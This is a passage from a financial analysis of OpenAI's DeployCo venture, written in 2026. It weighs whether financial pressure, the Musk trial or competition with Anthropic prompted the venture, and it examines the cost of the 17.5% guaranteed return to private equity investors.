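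Both suppliers came to OpenAI's defence. In Yahoo Finance's *Oracle, CoreWeave back OpenAI after report says ChatGPT developer missed sales*, Oracle said it was excited about the partnership and was still building capacity to meet "rapidly growing demand". CoreWeave called OpenAI "a terrific partner, but not our only one". CoreWeave also named Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google among its other customers, according to Stocktwits' *CoreWeave Tries To Shrug Off Ripple Effect From OpenAI’s Warning*. That should reassure CoreWeave's shareholders, but it has little bearing on whether OpenAI can pay. Oracle was still answering that question in November, when it said its OpenAI contract was fully funded (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*).

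Some analysts thought the market had overreacted. Dan Ives of Wedbush Securities told Estrada that he would buy shares in Oracle and the other companies whose stock had fallen. Munster accepted the Journal's account as "a true story" but called the reaction "an example of over-analyzing". He thought OpenAI's revenue was probably doubling each year, and that Friar's worry amounted to saying that the company had to grow. His firm holds a stake in OpenAI, so he had an interest in calming people down. He was also describing the long run, and a company with excellent prospects can still need more business customers quickly.

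### The dispute over when to list

A stock-market listing would give OpenAI another large source of money, but it would also require the company to publish regular accounts. By 30 January 2026, there were reports of a listing in the fourth quarter of that year. Nolan (2026) wrote that day in *A reported OpenAI IPO later this year may test investor tolerance* that OpenAI had begun informal talks with banks.

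Altman and Friar reportedly disagreed about when OpenAI should go public. On 5 April The Information reported that Altman wanted to list as early as the fourth quarter, while Friar had suggested inside the company that it might not be ready in 2026 (relayed in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Leaders At Odds Over IPO Plans*). She was also concerned about the financial risk of spending so much on computing. Notebookcheck adds that Friar had told colleagues earlier in the year that OpenAI might not be ready because it still had organisational work to do, and that Reuters could not verify the story. Later in April the Journal reported in a profile of Friar that she had privately suggested waiting until 2027 (quoted in *OpenAI’s CFO Reportedly Wants to Delay the IPO from 2026 to 2027*).

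The two positions would have led to different priorities. On Altman's timetable OpenAI had less than a year to show public investors a growing business with dependable customers, and a new company with 19 backers and a supply of clients could help with that. Friar's doubts about accounting and procedures were a reason to go slower, and a newly created subsidiary with a complicated ownership structure would add to the work. Rolfes sided with a later date, predicting a listing in mid- to late 2027, but warned that if Anthropic listed first, investors would judge OpenAI's shares by Anthropic's results. (OpenAI announced in June that it had filed to go public, without a firm date.)

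### The Musk trial

While the deal was closing, OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit that threatened its leadership and its legal form. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and later started a rival, xAI, filed the suit in 2024. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, when it was a nonprofit. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying its charitable purpose and enriching themselves by building a business.

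The trial ran for three weeks in Oakland, California, and the DeployCo announcement fell in the last full week of hearings.

- 27 April: The court seated a jury. The Journal published its report that night.
- 28 April: Musk began his testimony. Altman was in court, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026), and he returned on 30 April.
- 4 May: DeployCo's funding closed.
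- 11 May: OpenAI announced DeployCo.
- 12 May: Altman testified, as Ruwitch (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, reported.
- 14 May: Lawyers made their closing arguments, again with Altman present.
- 18 May: The jury found against Musk in less than two hours.

Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and undo OpenAI's 2025 conversion to an ordinary for-profit structure. He also sought money for OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, not for himself. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026) puts the maximum at $134 billion, while Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft together faced up to $150 billion.

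Bloomberg called the case an existential threat, and a complete win for Musk might well have been one. OpenAI's investors had received ordinary shares only through the 2025 conversion. If the court had reversed the conversion, they could not have been sure what they owned, and OpenAI probably could not have listed its shares until that was settled.

But a complete win was unlikely. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Fortune's Jeremy Kahn, who wrote during the trial's first week that most legal analysts thought Musk's case was weak. The jury decided that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had broken any promise to him. Its verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims the same day.

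Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). The judge suggested that the appeal would be difficult because when Musk knew enough to sue is a question of fact, and the jury had substantial evidence for its finding.

### Which pressures came early enough

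The Journal's report and the trial cannot have prompted the DeployCo deal, because Reuters described the talks with private equity firms as "advanced" on 16 March, six weeks before either event. By then OpenAI was offering investors preferred equity, which would pay them before other shareholders. Reporters had published the eventual sum, valuation and guaranteed return by 23 March, so the report and the trial do not appear to have changed those terms either.

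The underlying problems are older than the headlines about them, however.

| Pressure | When it arose | When it became public | Could it have started the talks? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed goal for ChatGPT users | End of 2025 | By February | Yes |
| Plan to list in late 2026 | By January | 30 January | Yes |
| Higher forecasts of cash burn | By February | February | Yes, if the talks began after OpenAI revised them |
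| Missed monthly revenue targets | Early 2026 | 27 April | Yes, if the talks began after the first misses |
| The Journal's report | 27 April | 27 April | No |
| The Musk trial | 27 April | 27 April | No |

None of the reports gives a start date for the talks. If they began in February, OpenAI's managers would have seen January's disappointing sales and could have been responding to them. If they began in 2025, the weak first quarter could at most have made OpenAI more eager to finish them. The lawsuit had been pending since 2024, so OpenAI could have planned around it, but nothing in the reporting connects the suit with the venture.

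Investors were already nervous. On 1 February Oracle announced plans to raise up to $50 billion for data centres and said it was "highly confident" that OpenAI could raise money and meet its commitments. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Oracle said it was ‘highly confident in OpenAI’s ability to raise funds’* that Oracle's shares rose the next morning but closed lower.

The idea that financial trouble led OpenAI to launch DeployCo is an inference from two sets of facts that appeared in the same few weeks. Rolfes does not mention DeployCo, and neither do the published summaries of the Journal's report. Although the dates can rule out some causes, they do not show that any of the remaining ones led OpenAI to act.

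The case is least convincing if it rests on a shortage of cash. DeployCo's $4 billion would cover less than two months of the burn OpenAI forecast for 2026, and the money was for DeployCo's engineers and acquisitions, not OpenAI's bills from Oracle. According to figures PYMNTS relayed in June, OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter, well under a quarter of the $25 billion it had forecast for the year, and ended March with $73 billion in cash and securities. The public did not know these figures at the launch, but OpenAI's managers presumably did.

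Pressure to grow before a listing fits the dates and sums much better, and it has some support in the reporting. Reuters wrote in March that the race to win over private equity firms was becoming more urgent as OpenAI prepared to go public. Its rival in that race, Anthropic, was also planning a listing.

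## The case that OpenAI was catching up with Anthropic

By spring 2026 Anthropic was winning the business customers on whom OpenAI's forecasts depended. On this view, OpenAI launched DeployCo to win some of them back and to reach undecided companies before Anthropic did. It would have had reason to do so even if its finances had been in good order. In March, Reuters presented the deal as a contest in which OpenAI was offering private equity firms better terms than Anthropic, which had historically been stronger among businesses.

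### Coding tools brought Anthropic its customers

Anthropic gained business customers largely through their programmers. Its coding agent, Claude Code, competes with OpenAI's Codex. In the second quarter of 2026, PitchBook (2026) put Claude Code's annual recurring revenue at $2.5 billion and its share of enterprise coding at 54%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, compared with 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

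Programmers are unusually valuable customers. An office worker may ask a chatbot a few questions a day, but a coding agent works in many steps and sends the whole conversation back to the model at each step. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026), this repeated text accounts for 96% to 99% of token spending on coding agents. Kharazian (2026), an economist at the corporate-card company Ramp, reported in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that engineering teams still accounted for 72% of the AI spending Ramp could assign to a department in October. So the supplier that programmers preferred was likely to collect most of the money.

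Patience's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May, mainly because of business customers and Claude Code. Differences in how the two companies count revenue cannot explain a fivefold rise in five months. Anthropic's main difficulty that spring was meeting demand. 凤凰网's *AI价格战升温* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, describes frequent outages and shortages of computing power as demand for Claude Code grew.

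### How easily a business can leave

Contracts tie business customers to a supplier, as PitchBook points out, while individual subscribers can cancel whenever they lose interest. Matt Kropp of BCG's AI unit told Reuters that switching to a competitor also becomes much harder once a company has integrated a customised model. He described "a big race to lock in" as many businesses and desks as possible.

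Coding tools are easier to replace. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026) called the cost of switching between Claude Code and Codex minimal, and Woolf notes that some coding programs let users change models with a single setting. David Zhu, who runs the start-up Reevo, told the Journal that the honeymoon with a single model supplier was over. His company was moving from Anthropic to OpenAI, partly to save money, but he said his preference could change again.

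Business customers are not automatically loyal. A programmer can try a rival's model in an afternoon, while a company that has built an agent to process insurance claims would have to test it again with the new model before trusting it. DeployCo sells systems like the claims agent, which would help OpenAI take customers from Anthropic or keep the ones it had.

### What the market-share figures measure

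Ramp publishes the most frequent comparison, which measures the share of its American business customers that pay each supplier in a given month. The table draws on Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*, *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026), *What drives AI adoption?* (2026) and *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, as well as the May and November editions.

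| Month | Paying OpenAI | Paying Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | 35.8% | 14.3% |
| January 2026 | 35.9% | 19.5% |
| March 2026 | 35.2% | 30.6% |
| April 2026 | 32.3% | 34.4% |
| June 2026 (new method) | 39.5% | 42.4% |
| October 2026 (new method) | 40.6% | 44.8% |

The sample covered more than 50,000 businesses in May, according to VentureBeat (2026). By June it had grown to more than 70,000, and Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* announced changes to the method, so the last two rows are not directly comparable with the others. Benaich (2026) explains in *AI adoption in 2026* that any payment counts. A firm with one subscription therefore has the same weight as one that spends millions. Many businesses pay both OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 50.6% paid for any AI in April, so at least 16% must have been customers of both.

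Сизов (2026) writes in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* that Ramp's customers lean towards technology and that the sample leaves out large enterprises that manage their spending through other providers. Ramp sells cards and expense software and uses the index to promote its research. It benefits when companies worry about AI bills, but has no obvious reason to favour either supplier.

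The April crossover cannot have prompted DeployCo, because Ramp published it on 12 May, the day after the launch. In February OpenAI still led in customers by 11 percentage points. But 赵's *AI“世纪IPO之战* relays a Journal report that in mid-September, businesses on Ramp spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time since December 2025. Anthropic had therefore led in spending for months before it led in customers, and for some time before Reuters reported the DeployCo talks in March. OpenAI's own sales figures would presumably have shown the same problem.

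OpenAI also risked losing customers in industries where it still led. In Ramp's March data, Kharazian found Anthropic ahead among companies backed by venture capital, by 66% to 59%, and in information, finance and professional services. OpenAI led in the other industries, but Kharazian expected them to follow the early adopters within months. Many companies owned by private equity firms are in those industries, so an agreement with the firms could help OpenAI reach them before they turned to Anthropic.

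Two other measures are more favourable to OpenAI. OpenRouter, a start-up that gives developers access to many suppliers' models, analysed about 120,000 businesses that use OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools. Anthropic's share of their combined spending on the two companies fell from three-quarters at the start of 2026 to about half in September. The sample consists mainly of AI start-ups, with some older technology companies and large businesses. OpenRouter has a commercial interest in evidence that customers switch models, because its business depends on them wanting a choice.

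VentureBeat's August survey asked companies which platform they mainly used to build and run agents. Of the 162 that named one, 33% chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). VentureBeat is a technology publication promoting its own research, and only 18 respondents chose Anthropic. The result need not contradict Ramp's, since a company can buy Claude Code for its programmers and build its customer-service agents on OpenAI's platform. But the survey suggests that by August OpenAI was stronger in the kind of work DeployCo sells than in coding.

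### Anthropic's own deployment venture

Anthropic announced its venture on 4 May, a week before OpenAI launched DeployCo. The founding partners in Anthropic's venture were the private equity firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. General Atlantic, Leonard Green, Apollo Global Management, GIC and Sequoia Capital also invested.

Anthropic's venture had $1.5 billion, compared with more than $4 billion for DeployCo. The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company, a $10bn enterprise AI bet* (2026) put the three principal investors' contributions at $300 million each. JBizNews' *Anthropic Forms $1.5 Billion Enterprise AI Services Firm* (2026) reported about $150 million more from Goldman Sachs, implying that the three were Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman. That would leave about $450 million for the other backers. The announcements do not give the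 ownership shares, but if these are proportional to investment, Anthropic holds about a fifth of the venture, while OpenAI owns most of DeployCo.

The work of Anthropic's services company is much like DeployCo's. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) gives the example of a group of medical practices whose clinicians spend hours each day on documentation, medical coding for insurers and requests for approval. Engineers would sit down with the clinicians and IT staff, then build tools that fit into their existing systems.

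Anthropic aimed the venture at mid-sized companies that lack their own engineers, such as community banks, manufacturers and regional health systems. It left the largest enterprises to partners such as Accenture, Deloitte and PwC. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture*, still saw the new company as a direct competitor to the big consultancies. OpenAI instead dealt with that conflict by bringing in three consultancies as investors.

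Goldman Sachs was the only investor to back both ventures, as Axios noted in May. Its head of asset and wealth management, Marc Nachmann, called Anthropic's venture "a compelling investment opportunity for our clients" in the joint release from Blackstone (2026). He also expected it to help the companies in Goldman's portfolio. By backing both ventures, Goldman could profit from demand for AI engineers whichever supplier won.

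The venture began operating under the name Ode with Anthropic in July. It is "Claude-first" but uses rivals' models where Claude is unsuitable (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic and Blackstone launch Ode, an AI implementation firm*). That makes it less useful for tying customers to Anthropic. In August, Ode bought a consultancy, its first acquisition since the launch (Hornstein, *Anthropic’s Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy*). By October, Anthropic was planning a similar business with the private equity firm Hg, with hubs in London and Berlin, according to a Financial Times report cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic and Hg reportedly plan AI consultancy for European firms*.

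Both companies were already negotiating in March, and nobody has reported which began first, so the closeness of the two launches does not show that one copied the other. The timing also fits OpenAI's own explanation, since two suppliers might have noticed the same shortage independently if businesses really lacked engineers who could install AI. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said demand for Claude was "significantly outpacing any single delivery model", which is close to what OpenAI said about its customers.

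### What private equity owners can and cannot deliver

A private equity firm can introduce a supplier to all its portfolio companies, and it has an incentive to press them to use that supplier if doing so raises their profits, because it can then sell them for more. Reuters wrote in March that these partnerships could provide access to hundreds of established companies. Axios pointed out that the private equity firms also had a defensive reason to take part, because AI threatened the businesses they had already bought.

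No published term obliges the portfolio companies to buy anything, although The Next Web describes them as a "captive" customer base. Owners can recommend DeployCo and may be able to impose it on companies they control. Managers still have to find a use for the system and get their staff to work with it, and they may have contracts with another supplier. The Next Web also warns that large software projects in private equity portfolios have a mixed record, and that the owners are generally better at restructuring finances than at integrating new technology.

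Some private equity firms doubted that they needed such a deal. Thoma Bravo, one of the largest owners of software companies, turned down both ventures, according to a person who spoke to Reuters. Its managing partner, Orlando Bravo, questioned the ventures' long-term profits, and many of its companies were already using AI tools. Other investors argued that large firms could deal directly with OpenAI or Anthropic without investing in the ventures. They suspected that some buyout firms were joining because their own investors wanted to see an AI strategy.

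Access to a company is also worth little if the company spends very little on AI. In October the median business in Ramp's sample spent $16.32 per employee per month. If the 2,000 businesses that DeployCo's partners sponsor had 1,000 employees each and spent at that rate, together they would pay all AI suppliers about $390 million a year, a little over 1% of the revenue OpenAI expected for 2026. At $801 per employee per month, Ramp's figure for the top tenth, they would pay about $19 billion a year. The private equity agreements are therefore valuable mainly if DeployCo's engineers can turn occasional users into very heavy ones.

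### OpenAI's summer price cuts

OpenAI competed with Anthropic through new models and lower prices rather than relying on DeployCo. In late June it presented three GPT-5.6 models: Sol, the most capable; Terra, the mid-range model; and Luna, the cheapest. *Sam Altman signals OpenAI price war* (Chang, 2026) reports that by mid-July Altman was considering cutting the price of OpenAI's flagship by 75% to counter Claude and cheap Chinese models. The table shows the main changes that followed, based on Woolf's timeline and, for Terra, Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Prices are per million tokens, for text the model reads and text it writes.

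| Date in 2026 | Company and model | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 July | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Luna | From $1 and $6 to $0.20 and $1.20 |
| 30 July | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Terra | 20% cheaper, at $2 and $12 |
| 21 August | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | From $5 and $30 to $4 and $20, for three months |
| 1 September | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | Repeated text 75% cheaper than in Fable 5; other prices unchanged |
| 22 September | OpenAI, GPT-6 Sol | New model at $2 and $10 |
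| 22 September | Anthropic, Opus 5.5 | New model at $4 and $20; Opus 5 had cost $5 and $25 |
| 29 September | OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Sol | Repeated text at half the GPT-6 Sol price; other prices unchanged |

The July cuts also applied to Codex and ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for office tasks (Moyo, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 costs amid AI price war*, 2026). Customers could get the August discount as credits on both products (Business Standard, *OpenAI cuts developer pricing for GPT-5.6 Sol model by more than 20%*, 2026). On 22 September, OpenAI and Anthropic released their cheaper models within hours of each other (Nolan, *What AI slowdown?*, 2026).

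OpenAI's price cuts targeted other competitors besides Anthropic. Woolf thinks the two companies are responding to each other's cuts, but argues that nobody lowers a price by 80% without some outside pressure. OpenAI's own comparison suggests that this pressure came from DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that Luna would have lost to at its old price. OpenAI gave a different reason in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), saying that its models had become cheaper to run and that it was passing on the savings. Competition would explain why OpenAI chose to make the cuts, which lower costs would have made affordable.

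The cheaper models helped OpenAI win business. David Hsu, chief executive of the software company Retool, told the Journal that GPT-5.6 was the "main catalyst" for its move to mostly OpenAI models, which he estimated cost about 20% less than Anthropic's. Anthropic made the choice easier by keeping data from users of its Fable 5 model for 30 days, when nearly all Retool's contracts required immediate deletion. Anthropic also took a hard line on discounts once customers had used up the tokens they had bought, according to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*.

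In September, OpenAI led Anthropic in spending by Ramp's customers for less than a week. In October, its token revenue from those customers grew 2.1%, while Anthropic's grew 0.5%. The share of businesses paying OpenAI hardly changed over the summer, which suggests that OpenAI gained mostly by selling more to existing customers. The Straits Times, carrying Bloomberg's report, credits the recovery to new models, price cuts and agents, and does not mention DeployCo.

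### Where rivalry and financial pressure overlap

The Journal's April report makes these two explanations hard to separate. OpenAI had missed its revenue targets partly because Anthropic was taking coding and business customers, as The Decoder noted. Losing those customers left OpenAI with less of the revenue it needed to pay for its data centres.

Reuters reported in March, citing two people familiar with the talks, that a joint venture could absorb the high initial cost of sending engineers to clients, which would ease the pressure on costs before a stock-market listing. It could also let the parent company report that business separately, to support its case to public investors. The sources' account is better evidence for a financial motive than the timing of the launch, but they were describing Anthropic's plans as well as OpenAI's.

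The explanations differ over whether OpenAI would have launched DeployCo if it had been in better financial shape. Anthropic's example suggests that it might have, since a company did not have to be short of money or missing its targets to want such a business. Anthropic announced its venture while its revenue was growing extremely fast, and later that month it raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation, above OpenAI's.

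OpenAI's price cuts also suggest that it was not simply short of cash, because cutting prices is a risky way to raise money quickly. The cuts make sense for a company trying to win back customers or one that needs to show growth before a listing. Competition explains why OpenAI wanted private equity partners and why it acted when it did, but it explains the terms OpenAI offered them less well, since Anthropic attracted its partners without guaranteeing them a return.

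## What the guaranteed return costs OpenAI and what it shows

Most of the evidence for the guarantee comes from unnamed sources, starting with the two in Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI sweetens private equity pitch amid enterprise turf war with Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI and five of the investors declined to comment when the Financial Times reported the terms in April, and OpenAI later left the guarantee out of its launch announcement, as Axios pointed out.

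### The reported terms

| Term | Reported figure | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside investment | About $4 billion in March, "more than $4 billion" at the launch | Bloomberg Law; OpenAI |
| Valuation before that money | About $10 billion | Bloomberg Law; Axios |
| OpenAI's contribution | $500 million, with an option to add $1 billion | Financial Times |
| Length of the investment | Five years | Financial Times |
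| Minimum return | 17.5%, which only the first of these sources calls annual | Financial Times; Reuters; Axios |
| Maximum return | A cap, at an unpublished level | Axios |
| Protection | Priority over the other partners and some cover against losses | Reuters |
| Control | Majority ownership and super-voting shares for OpenAI | OpenAI (majority); Financial Times (votes) |

The 17.5% return is almost certainly annual. If it were the total over five years, it would come to about 3.3% a year, and Reuters' sources would be very unlikely to have called that significantly higher than typical preferred investments.

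OpenAI's $500 million appears to be its own shares rather than cash. The Financial Times wrote that OpenAI would put in "its equity", and that DeployCo could pay for acquisitions with the OpenAI equity it held. The Next Web's *OpenAI to commit up to $1.5B of its own capital to DeployCo* describes the same contribution as capital. At the March valuation of $852 billion, $500 million of shares is about 0.06% of OpenAI, so the contribution would have cost it very little. The Decoder's *OpenAI raises over $4 billion for new enterprise deployment venture* lists the option as $1.5 billion instead of $1 billion, probably because The Decoder mistook the total for the option alone.

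The size of the cap is less clear. A person who knew the plans told the Financial Times that 17.5% was a floor and that the actual return should be "much higher". If Axios is also right, the cap must be well above the floor.

### Why the investment resembles a loan

OpenAI offered its investors preferred equity, which pays them first and limits their losses. Anthropic offered its partners ordinary shares without those protections, according to one source in the Reuters story on LexisNexis.

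DeployCo's investors are much closer to lenders than to ordinary shareholders. A shareholder owns a fraction of whatever the business turns out to be worth, which may be nothing, while a lender is owed a fixed sum on a fixed date, however well the business does. DeployCo's investors have a minimum return, a five-year term, a claim that comes before OpenAI's and a cap on their gains. The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026) suggests that private equity firms could assess the deal much as a credit fund would assess a loan.

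The investors have some ownership rights. They share in profits between the floor and the cap, and Reuters' sources expected the four lead firms to get board seats. A lender can go to court when a borrower misses a payment, but it is unclear from the press reports what DeployCo's investors could do if they didn't receive the return.

### What the promise could cost

Without compounding, the guaranteed 17.5% annual return on $4 billion is worth $0.7 billion a year, or $3.5 billion over five years. If unpaid returns also earn 17.5%, the investors' stake grows to $4 billion × 1.175⁵, or about $8.96 billion, a gain of about $4.96 billion. The public terms do not specify which method applies.

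The cost also depends on when the investors put in their money. In May, The Next Web wrote that they were putting in their $4 billion "across" the five years. If they paid a fifth of it at the start of each year, the guaranteed gain would fall to $2.1 billion without compounding or about $2.7 billion with it.

OpenAI has to pay only what the venture fails to earn. If DeployCo made the investors $400 million in a year, OpenAI would owe them the other $300 million. It would owe nothing if DeployCo made them the full $700 million, but that is a lot for a young services company. A consultancy with a 15% profit margin would need about $4.7 billion in annual fees to earn that much. DeployCo's investors are probably counting on the company becoming more valuable and on someone buying their stake at the end.

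In April, The Next Web put OpenAI's exposure at up to $700 million a year. That estimate is too low if OpenAI must also cover losses on the original $4 billion, as the protection against losses suggests. The table below compares the guarantee with ordinary shares for several possible values of DeployCo after five years. It assumes that the return compounds, that OpenAI covers any shortfall, and that the investors' $4 billion would otherwise have bought two-sevenths of the company. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

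| Value of DeployCo | Investors get with ordinary shares | Investors get with the guarantee | OpenAI must add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 8.96 | 8.96 |
| 5 | 1.43 | 8.96 | 3.96 |
| 14 | 4.00 | 8.96 | 0 |
| 31.4 | 8.96 | 8.96 | 0 |
| 50 | 14.29 | At least 8.96, up to the cap | 0 |

If DeployCo is still worth $14 billion after five years, OpenAI pays nothing, but the investors take $8.96 billion of the value. That leaves OpenAI about $5 billion, compared with $10 billion if the investors held ordinary shares. DeployCo would have to more than double in value for the guarantee to cost OpenAI nothing.

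If Axios is right that the investors' profits are capped, OpenAI keeps everything above the cap. That would weaken The Next Web's argument in May that OpenAI had given away too much of the gain from a spectacular success.

### Whether OpenAI needed the money

On the day of the Reuters report, the technology writer Om Malik gave a blunt financial explanation in *More Magic Math from OpenAI?* (om.co, 2026), arguing that OpenAI needed money and that "private equity is the last large pool of capital it can tap".

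Given OpenAI's losses, $4 billion looks too small for that purpose, and in any case the money belongs to DeployCo. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and at that rate $4 billion would last about five weeks. Losses were lower when OpenAI negotiated the deal. *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business* (Garfinkle, 2026) gives an operating loss of $20.92 billion for 2025, based on leaked figures, and at that rate the money would have lasted about ten weeks.

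OpenAI also had other investors. Eight days after Malik wrote, OpenAI closed its $122 billion round, in which individuals alone invested nearly as much as DeployCo was seeking. Malik fairly objected to such totals because only about $25 billion of the first $110 billion was a firm near-term commitment, but that is still six times what DeployCo raised.

Malik's second argument, that OpenAI was getting private equity firms to pay for its engineers' work, is better. OpenAI had already done something similar with data centres, where its partners did most of the borrowing. The Irish Times' *OpenAI partners amass $100bn debt pile to fund its ambitions* (2025) quotes a senior OpenAI executive describing the strategy as finding ways to "leverage other people's balance sheets".

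But the guarantee partly defeats that purpose, because the deal postpones the cost and leaves OpenAI with most of the risk. If DeployCo spends the $4 billion on engineers and their work does not pay for itself, the investors still expect a minimum return, and OpenAI has to provide the money.

Postponing the cost could still help a company that wants to go public. OpenAI plans to list in 2027, well before the five years end around May 2031. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI had no debt at the end of March 2026 and that about $665 billion of purchase commitments did not appear on its balance sheet. If OpenAI could count DeployCo's investors as shareholders, it would get something close to a loan without reporting any borrowing. There is no direct evidence that OpenAI wanted this, but it is a more plausible financial motive than a shortage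 of cash.

### How 17.5% compares with OpenAI's other capital

OpenAI's banks charged far less than the return it guaranteed DeployCo's investors. The credit line it arranged in October 2024 had an interest rate one percentage point above a benchmark overnight rate, or about 6% at the time, according to NBC New York. At 6%, borrowing $4 billion would cost $240 million a year, about a third of the $700 million guaranteed to those investors.

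The credit line was not a real alternative, though, because it was originally available for only three years and OpenAI would have had to use nearly all of it, leaving little for emergencies. The banks were also lending to OpenAI as a whole, so their rate is weak evidence of what anyone would charge to fund a new consultancy.

According to the Financial Times, 17.5% is roughly the lowest return a private equity fund might aim for. Funds aim that high because some of their investments fail, but DeployCo's investors get the same return with much less risk. The newsletter sensemaker calls 17.5% more than double the 8% preferred return that private equity firms usually negotiate. This comparison is less useful because the 8% isn't guaranteed and usually refers to what a fund must earn for its own investors before its managers take a share of the profits.

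Selling another $4 billion of OpenAI's own shares would have required no promise to pay anyone, and at the March valuation it would have given up less than half a percent of the company. This would have been cheaper than DeployCo's guarantee if OpenAI did badly, but much more expensive if it did well. In November OpenAI raised money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, at which $4 billion of shares bought in March would have been worth about $5.9 billion, or slightly less after dilution. The guarantee grows by about $0.4 billion over seven months. OpenAI could not have known the November valuation in March, but managers who expected the company's value to rise sharply had a good reason to prefer a fixed cost.

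The November round also shows that OpenAI still had the bargaining power to raise very large sums that autumn, but not at any valuation it wanted. *OpenAI closing on $30B 'bridge' funding round* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that investors from the United Arab Emirates had approached the company in September. OpenAI at first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026). It received $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, with up to $9 billion more possible, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026).

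### A sign of weakness

Malik wrote that "no healthy business needs to offer terms that OpenAI is offering". Anthropic gave its partners no guarantee, which supports his claim. Reuters reported that Thoma Bravo and at least one other firm turned down both companies' ventures, despite OpenAI's guarantee.

Other critics went further. According to BeInCrypto, the former BlackRock portfolio manager Edward Dowd questioned whether the arrangement was sustainable, and Alex Svanevik, who runs the crypto data company Nansen, said OpenAI had reached its "Terra Luna stage". Terra, a cryptocurrency system that collapsed in 2022, had attracted deposits by promising returns of nearly 20%. The comparison is overblown because Terra's promise applied to a large share of the money in its system, while the worst outcome in the table above would cost OpenAI about $9 billion, roughly 1% of its March valuation.

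A guarantee can also signal confidence. A carmaker that expects its cars to break down does not offer a long warranty, because it would have to pay for the repairs. Similarly, promising 17.5% costs OpenAI little if DeployCo does very well, and the cap lets OpenAI keep most of the gain. OpenAI may have valued DeployCo much more highly than the investors did and offered the guarantee to settle the disagreement.

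The guaranteed return may have helped OpenAI keep its majority of DeployCo. In April DeployCo had dozens of engineers and no published revenue, yet the investors accepted a valuation of $10 billion before their money went in. Start-ups often get a high valuation by giving investors extra protection, and without the guarantee these investors would probably have insisted on a lower one. If that valuation had been below $4 billion, their $4 billion would have bought more than half the company.

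This also complicates the comparison with Anthropic, which seems to own about a fifth of its venture. Anthropic's partners took more of the risk and probably got most of the ownership. OpenAI wanted majority ownership and more than three times as much outside money, so it had to offer investors another incentive.

### A fee for access to customers

In April, The Next Web described the logic of the deal as "distribution rather than capital". On this reading, the high return is what OpenAI pays private equity firms to introduce it to the companies they own. Sensemaker likewise describes the deal as renting a distribution channel, and argues that paying so much makes sense only if such channels are scarce and speed is decisive.

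If 6% is the ordinary cost of money and the rest of the guaranteed return is a fee, OpenAI is offering up to $460 million a year for access to the roughly 2,000 businesses that its partners sponsor, or about $230,000 for each. It pays the full amount only if the venture earns its investors less than 6%. A company with 1,000 employees that spent as much per head as the median business in Ramp's October sample would pay all its AI suppliers about $196,000 a year, which is less than the fee per business. One that spent like the top tenth would pay $9.6 million a year, and OpenAI could easily afford $230,000 to win it.

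But a guaranteed return is an odd way to pay investors for introducing customers. A sales agent usually earns a commission on what customers buy, whereas DeployCo's investors get at least 17.5% even if none of their companies buys anything. The guarantee therefore weakens their incentive to help, and the cap on their returns weakens it further once the venture is doing very well. Anthropic's partners have a stronger reason to bring in customers because they own ordinary shares. Private equity firms still gain when AI makes their companies more profitable, whichever supplier those companies use.

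Some investors argued that OpenAI already had access to the largest firms. If so, it was paying for their active help. The reported terms give the investors influence over how their companies use OpenAI's technology. That influence would be valuable to the firms, but it does not oblige them to promote the technology.

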